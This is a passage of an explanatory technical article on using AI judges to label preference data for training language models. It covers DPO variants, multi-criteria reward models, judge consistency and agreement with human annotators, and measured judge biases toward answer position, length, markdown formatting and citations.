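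Kim and Lee measured how often a model gives the more harmless of two replies a higher probability. DPO on UltraFeedback raised this rate from 37.0% to 41.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.9% to 47.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, the forum post *Where do LLM values come from* reports that supervised fine-tuning made Olmo 3 7B safer and DPO then made it less safe. But Olmo 3's developers labelled answers by the size of the model that wrote them, so that result doesn't come from binarising a judge's scores.

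### Keeping the size of the preference

Some alternatives still pick one winner from each pair but also record how much better it was. Wang and colleagues asked HelpSteer2's annotators whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the training penalty by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a small model's confidence instead. They train it on a limited number of human labels, let it score both answers in each remaining pair, and weight the pair by

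weight = 2 × (sigmoid(difference in scores) − 0.5).

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91. Close pairs therefore have little influence on the larger model. On a set of human-labelled conversations from Anthropic, this method with 30% of the human labels beat ordinary DPO with all of them. The researchers measured success with another reward model and ran each experiment once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

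Research on human ratings also suggests that extra detail can be useful. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on binary ones.

None of these methods determines which criterion should take priority when two conflict. A confident preference for answer A could still mean that its helpfulness outweighed its false statements.

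### Keeping the criteria apart

The simplest way to preserve the criteria is to store all four scores and choose the weights for each use. The developer of a medical assistant could triple the weight on truthfulness, while the developer of a brainstorming tool could emphasise helpfulness. Neither would need to run the judge again. But each set of weights produces a different set of pairs, and the developer has to train another model on them.

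With a multi-objective reward model, the developer can choose how to weight the criteria later, when training the chat model. The reward model learns to predict a separate score for each criterion, and the developer combines these scores in a weighted sum. Changing the weights doesn't require a new reward model, but the chat model must be retrained.

Predicting each score separately doesn't necessarily make a reward model more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained one model on HelpSteer2's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and another on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0%. The helpfulness-only model also doesn't require choosing weights to combine the scores. The difference in accuracy is small, and both models learned from human scores, so training on four AI-generated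 scores might give a different result.

Developers can also use separate reward models. The system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) has a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with eight billion. The safety model learned from expert labels on adversarial prompts and harmful answers. These labels provide evidence about safety that the four UltraFeedback scores can't, but this approach requires another dataset and another model.

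Kim and Lee keep the criteria separate during DPO by training four adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise frozen model. They train each adapter only on the pairs assigned to its criterion, and cut each criterion's set to 5,457 pairs so that the largest doesn't dominate. They then merge the adapters into one and train it further on all the criteria.

They compared this method with ordinary DPO and four other ways of using the separate scores. MODPO adds margins for the individual criteria to DPO's penalty. CPO includes target scores in the model's input, and RA-DPO adds scores to the preference data. Uniform merging averages the four adapters without further training. The table shows average results on five benchmarks.

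| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| MODPO | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| CPO | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| RA-DPO | 46.1 | 43.9 |
| Uniform merging | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| MAPES | 49.0 | 46.2 |

Most methods that used the separate scores beat ordinary DPO, but MODPO did worse on Llama, so keeping the criteria apart doesn't guarantee an improvement. MAPES made its largest and most consistent gains in honesty and truthfulness, but instruction-following sometimes got worse. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy on IFEval fell from 36.6% before training to 34.4% after.

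In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, training one adapter on the same pairs as the four separate ones lowered the average from 49.0 to 46.0. Assigning pairs to the four adapters at random lowered it to 45.3. Separate training and the choice of pairs for each criterion both seem to help.

The training data included 576 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions used in the evaluation, which affected every method. On the other 241 questions, MAPES scored 44.8% on the main multiple-choice measure, close to its 43.3% on the full set, so its result doesn't seem to depend on the leaked questions.

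Separation also has drawbacks. MAPES took 15% to 19% more GPU time than ordinary DPO. Merging the adapters badly damaged the Qwen model at first. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% before preference training, 0.3% immediately after the merge and 34.2% after the final training stage.

The criteria may also conflict less than the case for separate training suggests. Kim and Lee calculated the direction in which each criterion would initially change the Qwen model's weights, then compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions. The average was 0.51, and the lowest was 0.39, between helpfulness and instruction-following. At least at the start of training, a small change to the weights could improve all four criteria together. A single model can therefore learn much of what the criteria have in common, even if an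 average handles the remaining conflicts badly.

Putting target scores in the prompt can also vary the balance without training a new model for every use. MAPES does this for all four criteria. Kim and Lee warn that the results may depend on the prompt's wording and that requesting a score doesn't guarantee precise control. Asking for a truthfulness score of 5 also can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

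All these methods need separate scores, which cost more to collect than a single verdict. A distilabel tutorial from Argilla replaces the four criterion scores with one overall rating to reduce the number of requests to OpenAI. If each criterion needs its own request, this cuts the number by three quarters, but a developer who later wants to give truthfulness more weight has to run the judge again.

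## How far AI labels agree with people and with themselves

An AI judge may pick the worse answer whichever scoring format and averaging rule a developer chooses. Researchers therefore check its verdicts for consistency, agreement and correctness. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it receives the same input again. Its verdict agrees with a person's if the two match, and is correct if the answer it ranks higher is better. Researchers can check correctness only where something besides opinion settles the question, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program's test results.

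A judge can do well on one of consistency, agreement with people and accuracy, and badly on another. If it always picks the answer shown first, it will give the same verdict every time it sees a pair in the same order, but it will be right only half the time when the order is random. A judge and a person can also both prefer a fluent answer because neither noticed its false date. But if a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one of them is wrong.

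### Random and systematic error

Random labeling errors are equally likely for any pair of answers, while systematic errors consistently favor or disfavor answers with a certain feature, such as greater length. The two kinds affect training differently even when they are equally common.

Suppose that an annotator who makes no random errors would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that the judge reverses such a verdict at random with probability e. The judge then picks A in two cases: when it would have preferred A and doesn't flip, or when it would have preferred B and does. Adding the two gives

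P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If labels would favour answer A 80% of the time without errors, randomly flipping 10% of them lowers that to 74%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 62%. Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but the better answer still wins more often as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If exactly half are flipped, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and if more than half are flipped, they favour the worse answer more often.

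In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the hidden scores of these two answers would shrink from 1.39 to 1.05 if 10% of labels were flipped, and to 0.49 if 30% were. A developer can compensate by collecting more labels, which may be affordable at a cent each. The number needed to detect a preference grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped, so 10% flips require about 1.6 times as many labels and 30% flips about six times as many.

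More data doesn't correct systematic error. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and a judge labels 90% of those pairs correctly but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 65%, the same as if 35% of correct labels had been flipped at random. But the judge mislabels most pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so a larger dataset only reinforces the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

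Running the judge repeatedly doesn't correct a wrong date it has learned. But if such mistakes follow no pattern across prompts, adding more prompts will reduce their overall effect.

### Does a judge repeat its own verdicts?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own most common verdict on that task. The reversals were concentrated in a few tasks. For each model, the reversal rate was zero on about three tasks in ten and above 20% on eight of the 29.

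Several features of the experiment raised the rate. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and ran the judges at temperature 1, where a model draws each word at random according to its probability. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some reversals may be due to order rather than chance. Majority votes made the verdicts steadier. On average, 11 votes were enough to reproduce the 50-vote result 95% of the time, and the least stable tasks needed 15.

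An AI judge sometimes changes its verdict between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token and so should always give the same one. Ayyagari (2026) found this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* by running four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how servers group requests and round numbers, but did not test this.

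Gemini's verdicts flipped about 40% of the time on the items where they changed, so roughly one item in eight must account for all the changes. Rankings of ten models based on these verdicts had the same models in the top places in every run, because the flips largely cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. Training on thousands of pairs averages out flips in a similar way. By the formula above, a random flip rate below 5% would weaken the preferences by less than a tenth.

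Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, partly on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labelled for objective correctness. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the judges checked for it, 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but was among the three worst judges on JudgeBench.

Contradictions between a judge's verdicts on different pairs give a minimum for its error rate. Correct verdicts would be consistent, so the judge must have made at least as many errors as the changes Feng and colleagues had to make to get a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is about 4% when the answers come from models of very different ability and 14% when they all come from one model. The minimums for Llama-3.1-8B are 11% and 30%. The true rates could be much higher, because consistent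 verdicts can also be wrong.

The same researchers asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 of the questions. For each pair, one student saw the answers in one order and another saw them in reverse. The two students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, while Gemini's verdicts conflicted on 7.2% and 25.0%. Because Gemini judged both orders itself but no student did, these results don't show that an AI judge is more consistent than a person.

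### UltraFeedback's comparison with people

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of the test sets AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. Three undergraduate and graduate students independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss.

With three options, two annotators who choose at random will agree a third of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

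κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, the formula's expected agreement is one third.

| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one student, on average | 59.7% | 0.40 |
| Two students | 54.7% to 58.1% | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4 and the students' majority | 68.6% | 0.53 |

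The one-third rate of chance agreement is an assumption. If both annotators call 10% of pairs a tie and divide the rest equally between wins and losses, they agree on 41.5% by chance, and GPT-4's κ with an individual student falls to 0.31. The students gave more ties than GPT-4, so the true κ depends on how often each annotator chose each option.

GPT-4 agreed with the students slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. The difference could be due to chance, because with 400 pairs each percentage has a margin of error of about five points.

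The figure for the majority is higher partly because voting cancels some individual errors. Even so, Cui and colleagues found that each student matched the majority of the other three judges, including GPT-4, only 60.3% to 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have predicted the group's view better than any one student did. In a later comparison, Cui and colleagues removed pairs on which all three students gave different verdicts. If they did the same here, that would also have raised the majority figure.

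### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Results like these support an argument for replacing people with judges:

1. People often disagree about which of two answers is better.
2. The judge agrees with each person about as often as people agree with one another.
3. Therefore, the judge can replace a human annotator.

People disagree even with detailed guidelines. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate how much better one answer was than the other. Before any filtering, the raters' weighted κ, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and removed pairs where even those differed widely. Also removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878.

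The filtered figures describe the finished dataset, while the raw figure better reflects how often people agree. The researchers used the disagreements to identify which pairs to leave out, which they could not have done if each pair had only a single verdict from one judge.

GPT-4 also met the second condition, at least with these three students and these prompts. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make different errors. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each person picks it 75% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs. A judge that is also right 75% of the time will agree with each person on 62.5% of pairs too, even if all its errors are on pairs where the better answer is short, as long as people find those pairs no harder than the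 rest.

The agreement rates are identical, but the labels are not equally useful. A majority vote of three people would be right 84% of the time, whereas three runs of the judge would repeat its mistakes. Using the judge in place of one annotator in a group of three would do little harm, but using it in place of every annotator would spread its preference for long answers across the whole dataset. HelpSteer3's 6,400 annotators also have habits, but each person's affect only some of the labels.

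The argument is weaker still for factual questions, since people can agree about style without knowing which answer is right. In UltraFeedback's human check, GPT-4 and the students disagreed on coding, maths and logic, where GPT-4 recorded fewer ties and more losses for the researchers' own model than the students did. Cui and colleagues then asked an expert to find the correct answer to each question. They counted a win when only their model was right, a loss when only the other model was, and a tie otherwise.

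The expert recorded 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the students' verdicts. This suggests GPT-4 underrated the model's reasoning. However, the comparison uses overall rates, so the students and the expert may have disagreed on individual questions. The percentages also match 8, 5 and 6 out of 19, so the sample may have been very small.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a factual error in UltraFeedback's labels. The prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and asks for only a short answer. The correct reply, "LaVern Baker", got an average score of 2.75. A reply that named Cher and added an unrelated question got 3.25, and one that named "Mr. Featherstone" got 3.0.

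The researchers found this case by measuring how similar each answer was to one written by GPT-4o, then looking for the prompts where similarity agreed least with UltraFeedback's scores. They trained models on the worst-matching 1% of prompts, using either the original labels or labels based on similarity. Models trained on the similarity-based labels did better in three of four win-rate comparisons and worse in the fourth. The original labels for these prompts therefore seem less reliable than usual, but the evidence is mixed. Because the prompts were chosen for their mismatches, they can't show how common factual errors are in the whole dataset.

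Human labels can also have a low match with a second model. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, a separate reward model agreed with HelpSteer's human-based labels about as often as with UltraFeedback's AI labels.

### How newer judges compare

The GPT-4 that labelled UltraFeedback is several generations old. Norman and colleagues tested newer judges in March and April 2026. The table shows how often some of them matched people's preferences on MT-Bench and the correct labels on JudgeBench.

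| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.61 |

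Agreement with people barely changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, while correctness rose by more than 14 points. All 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% for agreement with people on MT-Bench, so choosing a judge by this score could easily lead a developer to one that is poor at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, nearly matched the two best judges on MT-Bench but trailed them by about 30 points on JudgeBench.

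Errors in the human labels may explain why agreement has stopped rising. The formula for random flips applies here, with p as the judge's accuracy and e as the error rate of the human labels. If people pick the worse answer 15% of the time, a perfect judge will agree with them on only 85% of pairs, and a judge with 90% accuracy on 78%. Human labels then understate the difference between the judges and hide any improvement beyond the annotators' own level. MT-Bench also depends more on taste, so skill at checking facts may matter less there.

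The MT-Bench percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, so they are not comparable with UltraFeedback's 59.7%. The treatment of ties probably also explains much of the gap that Norman and colleagues report between a judge's agreement on MT-Bench (about 85%) and its κ (only about 0.48), because they seem to have included ties when calculating κ. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is one third, 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.78.

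Their results may understate what the newest of these judges can do, because they switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists an average JudgeBench score for OpenAI's o3-mini of 74.8% at low reasoning effort and 86.2% at high effort. Longer reasoning can help a judge check a program or an argument, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 100% on coding and from 69.4% to 89.8% on logical reasoning, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions.

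Judges from 2025 still had trouble with exact constraints. On RewardBench 2, Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5% overall but 41.9% on precise instruction-following, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2% overall but 55.3% in that category. The low score of ActiveUltraFeedback's judge in this category therefore probably reflects a general weakness in judges, not just the averaging of four criteria.

### Specialist subjects and other languages

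Norman and colleagues used three benchmarks, all in English, and warn against applying their results to other languages. A judge that does well in English may miss unnatural phrasing or a wrong level of politeness in Korean. Researchers would need labels from fluent speakers to measure this.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues recruited people with relevant degrees to label science and maths answers, software engineers to label code, and fluent speakers to label answers in 13 languages other than English. Agreement (weighted κ) was 0.894 for science and maths, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the other languages, compared with 0.896 for general prompts.

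These figures also exclude outlying ratings and disputed pairs, so they overstate how often two specialists would initially agree. The lower figure for other languages could reflect differences in the annotators rather than harder pairs. Those annotators came from a different company and chose mild preferences more often, and less spread in the ratings can lower κ. Researchers could use these labels to test judges on the same pairs, but agreement among the specialists doesn't measure how well a judge would do.

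### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can also have people label some pairs and models label the rest. Liu and colleagues did this for SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They used the 26 million pairs that passed their checks to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

The first of the work's two stages covered about a million pairs. People checked one set of labels, and several language models labelled another set. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the labels people had checked. Where its predictions differed from the checked labels, they looked for similar unchecked pairs, since the reward model would probably get those wrong too.

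The number of similar pairs the researchers retrieved in this search depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If p was 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 led to four pairs and a p of 0.9 to one. The language models then labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompt as examples. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times.

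In the second stage, only models checked the remaining pairs, which had no human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the label could stay. If not, the language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on labels that people had checked and used it as a further test.

The resulting reward model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8%. Adding discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6%, so probably many of the public labels had favoured the worse answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

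To find out what people contributed, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of filtering the data in the first cycle. Filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved the reward model by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

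People had this advantage only when they had help. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for each pair, all written by a language model, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, run code and consult other language models. The three groups of pairs initially differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may not be real.

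The people and the AI judges in this comparison had different tools, so it doesn't show that people are better judges under equal conditions. An AI judge that could search the web and run code might close much of the gap. The comparison also covers only one of the eight cycles, and its AI judges date from 2025 or earlier.

A cheaper scheme would send people only the pairs on which a judge's choice changes between runs. If that is one pair in eight, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a human label costs $1.30, the human labels would add about 16 cents per pair on average. But this would miss errors that the judge repeats in every run. The search that Liu and colleagues used can find some of those errors, because it starts from disagreements with people. It is less likely to find kinds of mistake that don't appear in the human-checked sample.

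## Systematic biases in AI labels

A judge model may consistently favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or the one with headings and bullet points. Collecting more labels doesn't remove such a bias, so developers have to find it and correct either the judge or the data.

A judge is biased if its verdict changes when an irrelevant feature of the answers changes but their quality doesn't. A test for bias therefore has to hold the content fixed and vary only that feature. Often picking the longer answer doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because the longer answer may cover something that the shorter one leaves out.

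### Measuring bias with edited answers

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for 12 biases, from human-labelled pairs of answers in HelpSteer3. For biases such as length and formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the edited pairs, and the researchers kept those in which it still chose the answer people had preferred. This left 291 to 397 pairs for each of these biases. To test for position bias, they changed the order of the answers in 500 pairs.

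Their measure, called here the flip rate, separates bias from ordinary mistakes:

flip rate = pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before the edit.

If a judge is right on 400 original pairs and wrong on 80 of those after the edit, its flip rate is 20%. Pairs it got wrong before the edit don't count, since the judge may lack the knowledge to identify the better answer. The table gives flip rates in per cent. The last row is a reward model that scores each answer alone, so position doesn't apply.

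| Judge | Length | Formatting | Authority | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | – |

Flip rates overstate the harm for the better judges, because edits also turn some wrong verdicts into right ones. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by about two points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by almost 22 points. The filtering step may hide some bias, because it removed every pair in which the added feature misled Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

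A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not reliably predict how biased it is. Two of the reward models, both with eight billion parameters, were each right on about 83% of the unedited pairs, but one had an overall flip rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

Some of the 12 tests hold content fixed better than others. To test for racial and gender bias, Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer and left the worse one unchanged. The race version flipped 25.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts. But such a statement is out of place in a chatbot's answer, and a judge could reasonably mark the answer down for that. A fairer test would add a statement to both answers and change only the identity it mentions.

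### Position

Position bias is the easiest to isolate because swapping two answers does not change their content. JudgeBiasBench puts the better answer first in the original pair and second in the altered one. Qwen3-8B changed 45.8% of its initially correct verdicts after the swap. This design detects only a preference for the first answer, so a judge that favours the second would look unbiased.

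*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Each judge compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and the rates at which it chose the first and second positions differed by at most four percentage points. But a judge can easily recognize identical answers and declare a tie. Position may have more influence when the answers differ and the judge is unsure, which is the usual situation in preference data.

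Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, traced part of the position bias to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They ran 41 open-weight judges and switched off selected heads. Switching off the heads most strongly linked to position reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads picked at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. This suggests that the heads involved are fairly consistent across benchmarks, although much of the bias remains when they are off.

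Soumik compared the usual remedy, which records a tie if the verdicts in the two orders differ, with eight other strategies. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three of these strategies matched the human label. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. In LLMBar, one answer follows the instruction and the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, one order with reasoning |
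|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders helped slightly on MT-Bench but lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The difference is largely due to ties. People sometimes called a tie on MT-Bench, so a tie can be the right verdict there. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake, even if the judge chose the better answer in one of the two orders.

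A developer building a preference dataset can drop a tied pair instead of labelling it wrongly. For that purpose, the fall in LLMBar scores mainly means that some usable pairs are lost. The scores don't show how accurate the remaining verdicts were. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders, as described earlier, loses fewer pairs. Scoring each answer in its own prompt avoids position bias.

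### Length

Soumik used two kinds of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. In another 25, a program had cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that evaluates only content should rate the first kind a tie or prefer the shorter answer, and should choose the longer answer in the second kind.

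On the padded pairs, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer, at −0.12. On the cut pairs, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Since Claude didn't favor padding, its choice of the longer answer on the cut pairs was a legitimate preference for completeness. Llama and the two Gemini models also favored complete answers, but they favored longer answers even when the extra length was only padding.

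People can also favour longer answers, sometimes more strongly than AI judges do. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI verdicts on answers to scientific questions, using a statistical model that separates the influence of length from that of other features. In SciArena, a collection of 12,249 comparisons, people showed no reliable preference for length, while some of the AI judges strongly favoured longer answers. In ResearchQA, which has only 169 usable comparisons, length influenced people more than it influenced three of the four judges. An increase in length of one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points with people and by 5.9 to 11.2 points with those three judges.

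Part of the preference for longer answers also comes from the judge's instructions. Depth is one of the criteria in UltraFeedback's helpfulness rubric, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly will tend to choose longer answers. A developer who wants concise answers would have to change the rubric as well as the judge.

Length seems to have a simple representation inside the judge. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in these activations that corresponded to length and removed it while the judge was running. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges then slightly favoured short answers. However, agreement with human labels stayed the same. A judge without this bias still needs a sound way to tell which answer is better.

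Telling a judge to disregard length does little. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction, each of their four judges gave the same verdict as before in at least 97% of cases. Recalibrating the judge against human labels, discussed below, works better. A developer can also limit the length difference in the finished data.

The developers of Olmo 3 took the second approach. They found that the chosen answers in their preference data were much longer than the rejected ones, so they limited the difference within each pair to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, in the subsets for chat and multi-turn conversations.

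The filter removes pairs in which length is the most conspicuous difference, without changing any verdict. This weakens the association between length and winning in the training data, but length still predicts the winner if the chosen answer is, for example, 80 tokens longer in most of the remaining pairs. A developer could address this by keeping equal numbers of pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen answer. The filter also discards pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win because it was more complete.

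A length gap between chosen and rejected answers doesn't prove that a judge was biased. If the large model that wrote many of Olmo 3's chosen answers writes more than the small model that wrote the rejected ones, the gap would appear even without a judge. The filter is still useful in that case.

### Formatting and style

The largest bias in Soumik's comparison was for formatting. Each judge compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The order of the two versions could influence the verdict, so Soumik averaged over both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10.

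Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is legitimate. To find out how much, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human verdicts, the true human rate could be from about 45% to 70%, but even 70% is below the lowest rate among those four judges.

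JudgeBiasBench gives a more practical sense of the effect because its better-formatted answers are also the worse ones. In these comparisons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 22.1% of its correct verdicts, about twice its rate for length. The cause is uncertain, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges pick up such preferences from the ordinary text used in pretraining. Careful writers may format their work more often than careless ones. If so, formatting would be a useful clue to quality in that text, but it would mislead judges of chatbot answers because every chatbot can produce it.

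Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of it remained. Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging, but didn't test this. Doing so should remove the cue entirely, provided the developer keeps the original formatting when the user asked for a table or list. The developer can then attach the label to the original answers for training.

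### Authority and citations

Judges can also give too much weight to a cited source. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the wrong answer cites an invented book to support its claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Such citations changed 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts but only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the crude version of this bias mostly doesn't affect stronger judges.

Genuine citations are a harder case, because a good source is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. Hou and colleagues separately examined the number of citations and their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it keeps citing the same few. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four AI judges. The same increase in the number of citations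 lowered it by 3.5 points with people. The drop was clearly larger with only one judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, at 12.8 points, and for two others the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures are correlations, so they can't show on their own that the judges were wrong. Answers with diverse sources may be better in ways that the statistical model didn't capture. But the judges, unlike the people, couldn't open the sources, so any preference they had for diverse citations relied on how the list of references looked.

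The researchers then altered only the references in one answer of each ResearchQA pair. Replacing the publication years or scrambling the titles lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. The judges were therefore sensitive to damaged references, but their penalties didn't match how obvious or harmful the errors were. Every judge penalised wrong years in the past more heavily than years in the future, although a paper from the future is impossible. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles, which would mislead anyone trying to follow them up, lowered the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

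People in ResearchQA also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points for each standard deviation. The judges didn't react as strongly. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents so that they can check whether a source supports the claim, but they didn't measure how well this works. A simple program could at least catch mismatches between the citations and the reference list before the judge sees the answer.

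### A judge's own answers

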